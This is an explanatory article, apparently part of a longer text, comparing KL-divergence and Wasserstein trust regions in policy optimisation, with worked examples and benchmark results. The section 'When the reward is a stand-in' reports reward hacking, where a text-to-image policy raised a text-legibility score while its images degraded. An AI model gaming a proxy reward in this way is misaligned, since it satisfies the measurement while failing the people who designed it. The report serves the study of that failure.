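# Wasserstein trust regions and gradient flows in policy optimisation

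## Policies, proxy rewards and two ways to measure a policy change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game players and large language models. Policy optimisation methods directly adjust the policy, the program's rule for choosing actions, usually in many small steps. To keep the steps small, an algorithm needs a way to measure their size. Most algorithms measure how much more or less likely each action has become. A smaller family uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the actions themselves have moved. The two measures can give very different sizes for the same change, and they favour different updates. The choice may also affect safety, because the training reward is often only a stand-in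 for what the designers want, and a policy can learn to earn high reward without doing what they intended.

### A robot arm and its vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm has to place a cup on a shelf. Its *state* at each instant consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the cup. The *action* is what the controller does next, simplified here to a single number, the torque in newton-metres that the elbow motor applies. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. For a continuous action such as a torque, the standard choice is a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose mean and standard deviation a neural network outputs. In one state, the arm's torque might be drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The randomness is useful because always applying exactly 2 in that state would give no data on the effect of applying 2.5.

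After each action the arm receives a reward, say 1 while the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The goal of training is to raise the expected return.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definitions of three further quantities, which are used to judge single actions against that goal. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the arm takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return if it follows the policy from s. The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the arm's average return from its present state is 10, but applying a torque of 2.5 and then following its policy would bring an average of 11.2. The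 advantage of that torque is 1.2, so training should make torques like it more common.

The learning algorithm has to estimate these numbers from the arm's recorded attempts, and many do this by training a second neural network. This learned estimate of the action value or advantage is called the *critic*.

### When the reward is a stand-in

The reward in the cup example is easy to measure, but for most tasks that people care about it is not. Designers then train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that they hope will track the *true reward*, the outcome they want. For example, Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training language models on human preferences often relies on proxy reward models, networks that predict which answers people would prefer.

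*Reward exploitation*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, is a rise in proxy reward while true reward stalls or falls. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) documents an example in image generation. The policy was a text-to-image model, and the proxy was an optical character recognition score, which measures whether software can read the words requested in the prompt, such as a word on a storefront. Training with Flow-GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for such models, raised the score, but the images became noisy and unrealistic, with blurred backgrounds and visual artefacts. The score depends only on whether the text is legible, so it did not penalise these defects.

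He and colleagues trace the problem to two sorts of imperfect reward. A hand-written rule, like the text score, covers only one attribute of a good picture. A reward model trained on human preferences covers more, but it is accurate only for pictures resembling those in its training data, and a policy that improves its score may start to produce pictures unlike those. They also adopt a formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable, relative to a reference policy, if some policy that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition describes the end point of optimisation, not how many updates pass before true reward starts to fall, which might depend on the size of the updates.

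### Why updates stay small

Caution is needed even when the reward is perfect. Schulman and colleagues use an exact identity from Kakade and Langford that relates any two policies. The new policy's expected return equals the old policy's expected return plus the old policy's advantages, summed over the states and actions that the new policy encounters. But the recorded data cover the states that the old policy encountered. If the elbow now swings harder, the cup reaches the shelf at a different speed, and the arm enters states about which the data contain little or no information.

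The usual remedy is to ignore how the policy change affects which states are visited. This gives a surrogate objective that algorithms can compute from data from the old policy. The surrogate matches the true return in value and gradient at the old policy, so a sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate also improves the return, but this match does not determine how small the step must be.

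The critic adds its own error. The policy's torques have mean 2 and spread 0.5, so the arm has tried torques near 2.5 many times and torques near 6 almost never, and the critic's estimate at 6 is an extrapolation.

Schulman and colleagues proved that the new policy's return is at least the surrogate minus a penalty for distance from the old policy. The penalty is C times the largest KL divergence (a measure of difference between distributions, defined below) between the two policies at any state, where C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)² and M is the largest advantage in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 M, while the surrogate gain is at most 100 M, so the bound cannot guarantee improvement for any update whose KL divergence exceeds about 0.0025 at even one state. Schulman and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation, and their practical algorithm takes larger steps than the theorem would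 justify.

Language-model training has made the issue more pressing. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one piece of software typically generates the answers and another computes the updates, so the two can assign different probabilities to the same answer even with identical parameters. Practical systems also reuse each batch of answers for several updates, so by the last update the policy being trained is no longer the one that produced the data.

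### Two standard limits: TRPO and PPO

A *trust region* is a limit on how far one update may take the policy from the previous policy. TRPO, the trust region policy optimization of the 2015 paper, sets the limit in KL divergence. For an old policy p and a new policy q in a given state, that is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

a sum over all actions a, or an integral for continuous actions. It is the average, over actions drawn from the old policy, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. It equals zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric, so the order of p and q matters. No distance between actions appears anywhere in the formula. Relabel the torques at random, in the same way for both policies, and the result stays the same.

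TRPO then solves this problem at every update:

maximise the average of ( q(a|s) / p(a|s) ) · A(s, a),

subject to: the average over states of KL( p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s) ) is at most δ.

Both averages use data from the old policy. The ratio q/p corrects for this, so a recorded action counts double if the new policy would choose it twice as often. The theory calls for a limit at every state, but that would create too many constraints to handle. Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the average performed about as well. Solving this version still requires a linear approximation of the objective, a quadratic approximation of the constraint and an iterative solver.

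PPO, or proximal policy optimization, dispenses with that machinery. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write r for the ratio q(a|s)/p(a|s) and maximise the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" replaces any r outside the interval by the nearest endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the torque 2.5 has a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the term goes flat and further increases earn nothing. For an action with negative advantage the flat part begins at 0.8. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so that a ratio which has drifted in the harmful direction still receives its full correction.

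Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while penalties on KL divergence averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, negative because of one task on which the trained policy ended up far worse than random. Some restraint on the step is clearly necessary in this setting, but each task was run with only three random seeds, so the gap between clipping and the better KL penalties deserves less weight. PPO has since become a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among recent models whose training still clips the ratio for each token, the word or word fragment that serves as the action.

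Clipping removes the incentive to move the new policy further from the old one but does not limit how far it can move, as a two-action example from Li and colleagues shows. The old policy chooses each action half the time, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With ε = 0.2, both terms of the objective become flat once the new policy's probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, where the KL divergence is about 0.02. At 0.99 and 0.01, the objective has the same value, but the KL divergence is 1.6. As the second probability goes to zero, the divergence grows without limit while the clipped objective stays constant.

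A policy often keeps moving after it reaches the flat part of the objective, even though the objective there gives no incentive to move further. This happens because a neural network shares its parameters across all states, so an update that improves one sample changes the ratios of others, including those already past the limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its benchmark tasks, against a nominal ceiling of 1.2. Depending on the task, between 25 and 45 per cent of samples met the condition under which the overall gradient drives an out-of-range ratio still further out.

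*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) agrees that PPO's clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but points to a separate theoretical framework, mirror learning, that gives PPO guarantees of improvement and convergence. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), many implementations also add a cruder safeguard and stop reusing a batch when the measured KL divergence exceeds a set limit.

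The ratio is also a rough measure of how much a policy has changed. In an example from Qi and colleagues, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. Another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO does not clip this ratio of 0.81, although 19% of the total probability has moved.

Both algorithms compare the new policy with the *previous* one. Many systems also add a *reference penalty* on distance from a fixed starting policy. The training objective in He and colleagues combines a clipped ratio against the policy that generated the latest batch with a KL penalty against the original image model. A trust region moves with the policy, so many small permitted steps can still take the policy far from its starting point. The reference penalty discourages this drift because it grows with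 the total distance.

### Measuring the same change by distance

The Wasserstein distance is based on the work needed to turn one heap of sand into another, an idea that goes back to Gaspard Monge in 1781. Here the old policy can be pictured as a heap spread along the torque axis, and the new policy as another heap containing the same amount of sand.

A *coupling* is a complete moving plan. For every pair of torques it states how much probability travels from the first to the second. The amounts leaving each old torque must add up to the old policy, and the amounts arriving at each new torque must add up to the new one. In mathematical terms, a coupling is a joint distribution over pairs (a, b) whose two marginals are p and q. A plan may split the probability at one torque among several destinations. Each plan has a price, which depends on the *ground cost*, the chosen price of moving a unit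 of probability from a to b. (For torques the obvious cost is some function of the difference; for words the choice is much less obvious.) The Wasserstein distance comes from the cheapest plan. With squared distance as the ground cost it is W2, and Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, define it by

W2(p, q)² = the least possible average of (a − b)², over all couplings of p and q.

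W1 is the same construction with plain distance in place of squared distance, and no square root to take at the end.

For example, an old policy applies a torque of 1 or 3, each half the time, and a new one applies 2 or 4, each half the time. Moving 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 shifts every torque by one unit, which gives an average squared distance of 1. Moving 1 to 4 and 3 to 2 gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Mixtures of the two plans fall in between, so the minimum is 1 and W2 is its square root, also 1. The KL divergence for the same pair is infinite because the new policy never takes the actions that the old one took.

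For one-dimensional Gaussians both measures have exact formulas. Let the old policy have mean m₁ and spread s₁, and the new one mean m₂ and spread s₂. *Computational Optimal Transport*, a textbook by Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi, gives a simple geometric reading of W2: plot each Gaussian as a point whose coordinates are its mean and its spread, and *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) identifies W2 with the ordinary straight-line distance between the points. So

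W2² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The KL formula, as it appears in *Information Geometry Connecting Wasserstein Distance and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2017), is

KL = log(s₂/s₁) + ( s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)² ) / (2s₂²) − 1/2.

If both policies have the same spread s and their means lie a distance m apart, these reduce to W2 = m and KL = m²/(2s²). The spread has vanished from one expression and dominates the other. Some changes to the elbow torque show how far apart the two measures can be:

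| Old policy | New policy | KL (old ‖ new) | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 2, spread 1 | mean 2.5, spread 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| mean 2, spread 0.1 | mean 2.5, spread 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| mean 2, spread 0.01 | mean 2.5, spread 0.01 | 1,250 | 0.5 |
| mean 2, spread 1 | mean 2, spread 0.1 | 47.2 | 0.9 |
| mean 2, spread 0.1 | mean 2, spread 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In each of the first three rows, the policy change makes the arm push half a newton-metre harder. W2 is the same in all three, but KL grows ten-thousandfold as the policy becomes more certain. The last two rows show that KL is asymmetric, since it is far larger for narrowing a policy than for widening it.

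The clipped ratio has another weakness when a policy narrows. Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence can be unbounded even when the ratio at the sampled action stays inside the clipping range. Say the old policy has mean 2 and spread 1, and the sampled torque was 2. A new policy with mean 2.03 and spread 0.01 gives that torque almost the same probability density, so the ratio is close to 1 and is not clipped, even though the KL divergence between the two policies is about 5,000.

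The formulas also show how far the mean can move under a given limit. If the spread stays fixed, a KL limit of 0.02 lets the mean move by a fifth of the spread. That is 0.2 newton-metres for a policy with spread 1 but 0.002 for one with spread 0.01, so a policy whose spread has become small can barely move in one update. A W2 limit allows the same movement for both policies. This could be an advantage, since the arm will probably respond to an extra 0.2 newton-metres in much the same way whatever the policy's spread. But it also weakens the protection a trust region is meant to give. If a policy with spread 0.01 moves its mean by 0.2, it has moved twenty spreads, to torques that the old policy almost never tried, where the critic's estimates are again extrapolations. A W2 limit therefore relies much more than a KL limit on the assumption that action values change smoothly from one torque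 to the next.

The two measures differ most for deterministic policies. Suppose the old policy always applies a torque of 2 and the new one always applies 2.001. The new policy gives zero probability to the only action the old one takes, so the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator and the KL divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite if the new torque were 200. The Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two actions, here 0.001, because the only possible coupling moves all the probability from the old torque to the new one. Zhu and colleagues use this case to introduce the subject. The Gaussian formulas approach the same results as the spread s shrinks to zero, since W2 stays at m while the KL divergence, m²/(2s²), goes to infinity. A KL trust region therefore prevents a deterministic policy from changing at all, whatever the finite limit δ, whereas a Wasserstein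 trust region can allow a move from 2 to 2.001 while ruling out a move to 200.

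## Trust regions measured by transport cost

Replacing the KL limit in TRPO with a Wasserstein limit gives a trust region that depends on how far actions move. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, worked out this version for finite sets of actions. With p for the old policy and q for the new one, each update solves

maximise the average over states of Σ q(k|s) · A(s, k), summed over actions k,

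subject to: the average over states of W( q(·|s), p(·|s) ) is at most δ.

W is the Wasserstein distance, and the designer supplies its ground cost as a table D, in which D(k, j) is the cost of moving from action j to action k. Both averages run over the states that the old policy visits, as in TRPO. Unlike TRPO, the problem allows q to be any assignment of probabilities to actions, not only one that a particular neural network can produce. This freedom is what makes an exact solution possible. (Song and colleagues called their method Wasserstein Policy Optimization, but a different algorithm from 2025 has the same name.)

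### From a limit to a price

The new limit can be enforced by choosing the transport plan directly and deriving the new policy from it. This avoids a separate search for the lowest-cost plan, which computing the Wasserstein distance would otherwise require. Let f(k|j) be the share of the probability on old action j that goes to action k. The new policy is then q(k) = Σ p(j) · f(k|j), summed over j, and both the expected advantage and the transport cost are linear in the shares f. The chosen plan doesn't have to be the lowest-cost one, because if it stays within the limit, the lowest-cost plan does too.

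The next step swaps the limit for a price β, known in optimisation as a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose each unit of transport cost reduces the objective by β units of advantage. At a fixed price, the actions and states no longer compete for a shared budget, so each can be treated separately. All the probability on action j in state s goes to the action k with the highest value of

A(s, k) − β · D(k, j).

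Staying at j costs nothing, so probability leaves j only when the gain in advantage is larger than the price of the trip.

It remains to find the right price, which is the one that minimises the dual function

F(β) = β · δ + the average over states of Σ p(j|s) · max over k of [ A(s, k) − β · D(k, j) ].

For any β, F(β) is at least the best expected advantage that any policy within the limit can reach, and the minimum of F equals that advantage, a property called strong duality. A search over the single number β can therefore replace a search over all policies. Where F is differentiable, its slope is δ minus the transport cost of the plan for that β, so the search raises β when that cost exceeds δ and lowers β when it is below δ. Song and colleagues also give an upper limit for the search. Once β exceeds the largest ratio of advantage gained to distance travelled, over all pairs of actions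 and all states, no move gains more advantage than β times its distance, so the policy stays as it is.

### An example with three actions

Consider an example in which one state has three actions. Their old probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their advantages are 0, 1 and 3, up to a constant that does not affect the choice. The distance between the first two actions is 1, and the third is at distance 4 from both.

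At β = 0.7, the probability on the first action can stay and score 0, move to the second and score 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, or move to the third and score 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. It moves to the second. The probability on the second action scores 1 by staying and 0.2 by moving to the third, so it stays. At lower prices the long trip becomes worthwhile:

| Price β | New policy | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |
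| between 2/3 and 1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 2.4 |
| below 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.6 |

When the penalty per unit of distance falls below 2/3, the first action's probability moves directly to the third action instead of the second. The second action's probability stays in place until the penalty falls below 1/2, because it would move the same distance for a smaller gain.

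The transport costs in the table jump from 0.6 to 2.4, so no row uses up a limit of δ = 1. For this limit, F is smallest at β = 2/3, where the first action's probability scores 1/3 whether it moves to the second action or the third. The exact solution sends 7/9 of this probability to the second action and 2/9 to the third, which brings the cost to exactly 1 and gives a new policy of about (0, 0.77, 0.23). Such ties are normal for finite action sets, because F is piecewise linear and its minimum generally lies at a corner, where some action has two equally good destinations.

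Song and colleagues note that ties call for a further small optimisation, but their stated update sends all of an action's probability to a single destination. Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues, working from an earlier version of Song's paper, let the update split that probability between destinations in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (2022). Their example is a policy that always goes left when going right is better, with a transport cost of 1 for switching. Under a limit of 0.01, the exact update moves 1 per cent of the probability each time and finishes after 100 updates. A rule that cannot split probability must either leave the policy unchanged or break the limit by moving everything at once.

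The KL counterpart of the update multiplies each old probability by exp(A/η) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where η is the weight on the KL penalty. This form penalises KL(q ‖ p), the reverse of the order in TRPO's limit. With η = 1, the three-action policy becomes about 0.18, 0.24, 0.59. Every action keeps some probability. The distances between actions don't affect the update, so swapping the positions of the second and third actions would leave the result unchanged. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whereas a transport update can move probability onto it.

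The transport update can be less cautious than the KL update. At β = 0.6 it puts 0.7 on the distant third action, more than the KL update does. The KL result has a transport cost of about 1.95, and the exact transport update with that budget gives roughly 0, 0.45, 0.55. The two methods then put similar probability on the best action, but the transport update removes all probability from the worst action and moves part of it to the neighbouring action, while the KL update reduces the probability of both weaker actions.

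### Softening the jump

In the example, a small change in price from 0.7 to 0.65 raises the third action's probability from 0.1 to 0.7. Song and colleagues therefore also developed a smoother version based on the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts a multiple 1/λ of the plan's entropy from its transport cost. Entropy is high when a plan spreads probability over many destinations, so the best plan no longer sends everything to one place. The share of action j's probability that goes to action k becomes proportional to

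exp( (λ/β) · [ A(s, k) − β · D(k, j) ] ).

This rule uses the same score as before, but with a soft choice in place of the maximum. With λ = 7 and β = 0.7, the new policy's probabilities are about 0.02, 0.72 and 0.26. Lowering β to 0.65 changes them to about 0.01, 0.52 and 0.48, a much smaller change than under the hard rule. As λ grows, the soft rule approaches the hard one.

The smoothing also makes the dual function differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can find the multiplier. However, the soft rule moves some probability to neighbouring actions even when all advantages are equal and changing the policy would bring no gain. Song and colleagues regard this extra spread as useful for exploration.

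The exponential makes the Sinkhorn update look like the KL update, but the Sinkhorn update still moves probability between actions, and the distances between them still affect where it goes. The KL update only rescales each action's probability.

### Continuous actions

For torques and other continuous actions, an exact solution has to handle infinitely many possible destinations. Terpin and colleagues proved that the same approach still works. In the notation used so far, their result for a ground cost c(a, b) is that the best expected advantage within the limit equals

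the minimum over β ≥ 0 of: β · δ + the average over s and a of max over b of [ A(s, b) − β · c(a, b) ],

where the states s and actions a come from the old policy. The sets of states and actions must be compact (for torques, this means a closed range with finite ends), and the rewards, transitions and advantages must vary continuously. The cost must also be continuous, and staying put must be free. It does not have to be symmetric, so a designer may make moving from a to b dearer than moving back.

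The proof shows that the dual is a convex function of β with a minimum at some finite β. At that β, each old action has a set of best destinations. The total transport cost is at most δ if every action goes to its nearest best destination, and at least δ if every action goes to its farthest. Sending some fixed share of the probability to the nearest destinations and the rest to the farthest therefore makes the total cost exactly δ. When each action has only one best destination, the update is a map that moves each old action a to a new action T(s, a).

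The robot arm from earlier gives a concrete case. Suppose that, in one state, the advantage of torque b is −(b − 3)² plus a constant, so the best torque is 3. The old policy is a Gaussian with mean 2 and spread 0.5, and the ground cost is squared distance. (A Gaussian has no finite range, so the theorem strictly covers only a truncated version, but the calculation is the same.) Setting the derivative of −(b − 3)² − β(b − a)² to zero gives

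T(a) = a + (3 − a) / (1 + β).

At β = 4, every torque moves a fifth of the way to 3. The new policy is a Gaussian with mean 2.2 and spread 0.4. The average squared displacement is 0.05, so β = 4 is the right value for a limit of 0.05. A KL update with η = 2 gives nearly the same result, with a mean of 2.2 and a spread of about 0.45.

The two updates give very different results when the old policy is nearly deterministic. If its spread is 0.01, the transport update with the same penalty weight still moves the mean to 2.2, while the KL update with the same η moves it only to about 2.0001. The KL update rescales the probability the old policy already gives each action, which is almost zero near 3, whereas the transport update moves the existing probability to new actions.

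Designers can also fix the penalty coefficient in advance instead of a limit on the transport cost. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a Wasserstein penalty as the trust region and mentions an explicit limit as the alternative. When the transport cost is squared distance, such a penalised update is an instance of the JKO step, the basic unit of a Wasserstein gradient flow.

### What the guarantees require

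Song and colleagues proved that their update never lowers the expected return if the advantages are exact. Probability moves from action j to action k only if A(s, k) is at least A(s, j) + β · D(k, j). The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so the new policy's average advantage in each state is at least β times the transport cost there. The Kakade–Langford identity gives the change in expected return by adding up these averages over the states that the new policy visits. None of the averages is negative, so the expected return cannot fall.

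The TRPO bound of Schulman and colleagues includes a penalty because a new policy may do worse in some states and then visit them more often. The exact transport update needs no such penalty because its expected advantage over the old policy is non-negative in every state. This holds for every β, including zero, where the policy moves all its probability to the best actions at once. With exact advantages, monotonic improvement therefore does not require a trust region.

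Limiting the update is useful because advantage estimates contain errors, but the guarantee of improvement is weak when they do. If every estimated advantage is within e of the true one, the guaranteed change in return falls by 2e/(1 − γ). The factor 2 allows for an estimate that is e too high for the destination action and e too low for the origin action, and 1/(1 − γ) is the total discounted weight of all time steps. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the loss is 20. Zhu and colleagues point out that the update is sure to improve the policy only if the gain from moving exceeds this loss. Terpin and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for continuous actions, with the same loss term, and Song and colleagues note that KL methods also have this term.

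The number e is the largest error over all states and actions, including actions that the old policy almost never tries. The bound therefore does not account for the critic likely being more accurate near actions that policy takes often. A distance limit may well help by keeping the new policy near those actions, but the theorem does not establish this.

A second theorem shows that the policy's return converges to the best possible return if β decays to zero. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a starting distribution that covers every state, exact advantages and non-negative rewards (which adding a constant can always ensure). Under these assumptions, the largest gap between the policy's state values and the best possible ones after each update is at most γ times its previous size, plus β times the largest entry in D. The Sinkhorn version has a similar bound with a larger added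 term, and it also converges as β decays.

The convergence result depends on β decaying to zero, as the three-action example shows. With β fixed at 1.1, no probability ever moves, although the third action is better than the first by 3. Because the policy does not change, its advantages do not change either, so later updates also leave it where it is. For a constant β, the theorem guarantees only that the final gap is at most β times the largest cost, divided by 1 − γ. As β falls to zero, the penalty disappears and the update approaches ordinary policy iteration, which always switches to the best action.

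### One budget for all states

Both methods limit the transport cost averaged over states. This requires only one Lagrange multiplier, whereas limiting the cost in every state would require one for each state. Song and colleagues' 2023 paper defines the limit as an average, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a separate limit for each state.

An average limit does not cap the change in any single state. Suppose an agent visits two states equally often. The first is the three-action example, and the second is the same but with advantages ten times larger. With a limit of 0.6 in each state, the policy in both becomes 0, 0.9, 0.1. With an average limit of 0.6, the second state uses all of the 1.2 allowed across the two states, because its moves gain more advantage per unit of transport cost. Its policy becomes 0, 0.7, 0.3, and the first state's policy does not change. The average expected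 advantage rises by 5 instead of 3.3, but the policy changes only in the state with the largest estimated advantages, even if those estimates are wrong.

An average constraint protects rarely visited states even less. If a state accounts for one visit in a thousand, moving all of its action probability a distance of 4 adds only 0.004 to the average transport cost. The new policy may then visit that state more often than the old one did.

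Zhu and colleagues warn that limiting the average KL or Wasserstein distance does not by itself guarantee improvement. The exact update avoids this problem when advantages are exact, because using one penalty weight for all states still leaves no state worse off. The warning applies to neural network policies because all states share the same parameters.

### What the experiments ran

The exact update assumes that action probabilities can be chosen freely in every state and that every action has a reliable advantage estimate. The experiments come close to meeting these assumptions only on small problems, where a table can store the whole policy.

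Song and colleagues estimated advantages from recorded attempts and a learned value network. On Taxi, a grid task in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger, solving for β at every update took 1,224 seconds per run. In most experiments they instead solved for β only until it settled, which took about the first fifth of training on Taxi, and then let it decay in proportion to 1/log k, where k is the number of updates. This cut the time on Taxi to 648 seconds. It also meant that for most of training a slowly falling penalty replaced the fixed limit on step size.

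For continuous actions, the method replaced the table with an implicit quantile network, which takes a state and a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the corresponding quantile of the action distribution. This network can represent many distributions besides Gaussians. At each of 64 sampled states, the method sampled 32 actions, calculated how probability should move among them, and trained the network towards the result.

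Terpin and colleagues ran the exact update, including the division at ties, on two tasks with finitely many states and actions. Their continuous version, OT-TRPO, departs much further from the theory. The policy was a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, and a neural network supplied its mean m(s). Their advantage estimates came from recorded attempts, so each covered only the action b that the policy had actually taken, and the maximum over all destinations was out of reach. For this case they give a simpler objective, the sum over visited states of

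max( A(s, b) − β · (m(s) − b)², 0 ),

which gradient steps on the network's parameters then increase. When the first term is positive, its gradient pulls the mean towards b with a force proportional to β and to the distance between them. The size of the advantage determines only whether there is a pull at all, and actions with negative advantages have no effect. The update keeps the idea of moving towards better actions nearby, but it cannot change the spread or divide probability between two destinations.

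It also does not enforce the limit. Terpin and colleagues acknowledge that following the gradient to convergence could take the policy outside the trust region, and in practice they stop after a few passes through the data. They also found that the gradient can vanish when the limit does not bind, because the limit's Lagrange multiplier is then zero.

Terpin and colleagues also tested a version closer to the theorem. They trained a neural network to estimate advantages and searched for the best destination among 2 to 32 sampled actions. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the final scores were between 305 and 497, compared with 2,939 for the simpler method. Scores did not improve steadily with more candidates. Terpin and colleagues suspect that the update is sensitive to biased estimates near the policy's mean. That would fit the exact update, which selects the action with the highest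 estimated advantage after subtracting the transport cost, even when the estimate is too high.

### How well the methods performed

Song and colleagues compared their method with TRPO, PPO and A2C, an actor-critic method without a trust region, on ten tasks. They used five random seeds for each of the five tasks with discrete actions and ten for each of the five simulated robots. The hard version had a higher average score than all three baselines on nine tasks, though on one of them, Chain, its lead over TRPO was well within the noise. PPO did better on Acrobot, where the goal is to swing up a two-link pendulum, scoring −103 against the hard version's −162. The Sinkhorn version usually learned faster but ended with a lower score than the hard version on every task except Cliff Walking, a grid task with a heavily penalised drop beside the shortest path.

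The robot experiments also included two earlier Wasserstein methods, BGPG and WNPG, which compare summaries of a policy's behaviour instead of its action distributions. The hard version scored higher than both on all five robots, and one-sided t-tests supported each difference at the 90 per cent level.

In the most direct comparison of the two distances, Song and colleagues ran their framework on Chain with a KL limit and with a Wasserstein limit, keeping the rest of the method fixed. They also varied the number of samples used to estimate the advantages. KL did slightly better with 1,000 samples, and Wasserstein did better with 250 or 100. Their explanation is that a small error in the advantages does not outweigh the transport cost, whereas the KL update responds to any difference. This is plausible for small random errors, but a large overestimate would still outweigh the transport cost.

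Terpin and colleagues tested their method on six tasks with ten seeds each, comparing it with the same three baselines and, where they applied, the earlier transport methods. Four of the tasks appear in both papers. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over the last tenth of training, and the transport column shows each paper's own method.

| Task | Paper | Transport method | TRPO | PPO |
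|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Song and colleagues | −45 ± 27 | −202 ± 3 | −381 ± 34 |
| Taxi | Terpin and colleagues | 3 ± 3 | −51 ± 11 | −200 ± 0 |
| Cliff Walking | Song and colleagues | −35 ± 15 | −159 ± 94 | −3,290 ± 2,106 |
| Cliff Walking | Terpin and colleagues | −14 ± 0 | −568 ± 0 | −5,001 ± 0 |
| Hopper | Song and colleagues | 3,208 ± 259 | 2,035 ± 248 | 2,321 ± 233 |
| Hopper | Terpin and colleagues | 2,939 ± 162 | 3,130 ± 230 | 1,388 ± 127 |
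| HalfCheetah | Song and colleagues | 2,050 ± 108 | 1,158 ± 35 | 1,628 ± 136 |
| HalfCheetah | Terpin and colleagues | 4,818 ± 4 | 2,561 ± 114 | 5,078 ± 126 |

TRPO's scores can differ between the two papers by as much as the scores of different methods differ within one paper. On Hopper, TRPO scores about 1,100 points more in the second paper than in the first, which is nearly the whole lead that Song and colleagues report over it. On Taxi, Terpin and colleagues also ran the method of Song and colleagues, which scored −65 against TRPO's −51, reversing the earlier result. The papers used different implementations, settings and versions of the robot simulations, and probably different amounts of training, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But they do show that a lead over TRPO in one paper is weak evidence that the distance measure is responsible.

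OT-TRPO's scores on continuous tasks are mixed, although Terpin and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the alternatives. It clearly did best on Swimmer, scoring 359 against 239 for TRPO. But TRPO had the higher average on Hopper, PPO did on HalfCheetah, and on continuous Mountain Car OT-TRPO roughly tied with the two earlier Wasserstein methods, BGPG and WNPG. OT-TRPO also trained more slowly than TRPO, taking 8,031 seconds against 5,606 on Hopper and about twice as long on Swimmer, though BGPG and WNPG were slower still.

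Their evidence for dividing probability at ties is stronger, because they ran both finite-action updates in the same code with the same settings. Adding the division raised the score from −65 to 3 on Taxi and from −23 to −14 on Cliff Walking. Without it, 72 per cent of the updates on Taxi exceeded the limit.

The results on discrete tasks in both papers give little evidence about whether measuring distance between actions helps. Terpin and colleagues used a ground cost of 1 between any two different actions in their main comparisons. Song and colleagues list the same cost for their discrete tasks, although they report that a more informative cost did better on Taxi. Under the uniform cost, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, which is the total probability that moves from one action to another. Because all actions are equally far apart, any probability that moves goes to the action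 with the highest estimated advantage.

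## Choosing which actions count as close

Under the uniform cost, a Wasserstein limit restricts only how much probability moves. With any other ground cost, the designer judges which actions are similar, and the update favours moving probability between them. For example, Song and colleagues got better results on Taxi with a cost that put the four driving directions in one group and picking up and dropping off the passenger in another. The cost was 1 within each group and 4 between the groups. They give no figures for the improvement.

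### A grid world where turning round is cheap

Song and colleagues motivate their method with a smaller example that uses the same kind of cost. A player starts in the middle of seven cells, five ordinary and two with prizes, and can go left, go right or pick up. Each move gives a reward of −1. Picking up ends the episode and gives −3 in an ordinary cell, 5 at one prize and 10 at the other. Left and right are 1 apart, and picking up is 4 away from both. The KL and Wasserstein versions each have a limit of 1.

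The Wasserstein version reached the best policy in fewer updates. One Wasserstein update could switch the policy from left to right in several cells, while a KL update could switch it in only one. The KL version also stayed at a short-sighted policy from the second update to the fourth.

For example, the policy might go left in one cell with probability 0.8 and choose each of the other two actions with probability 0.1. The table shows the size of two possible changes to these probabilities.

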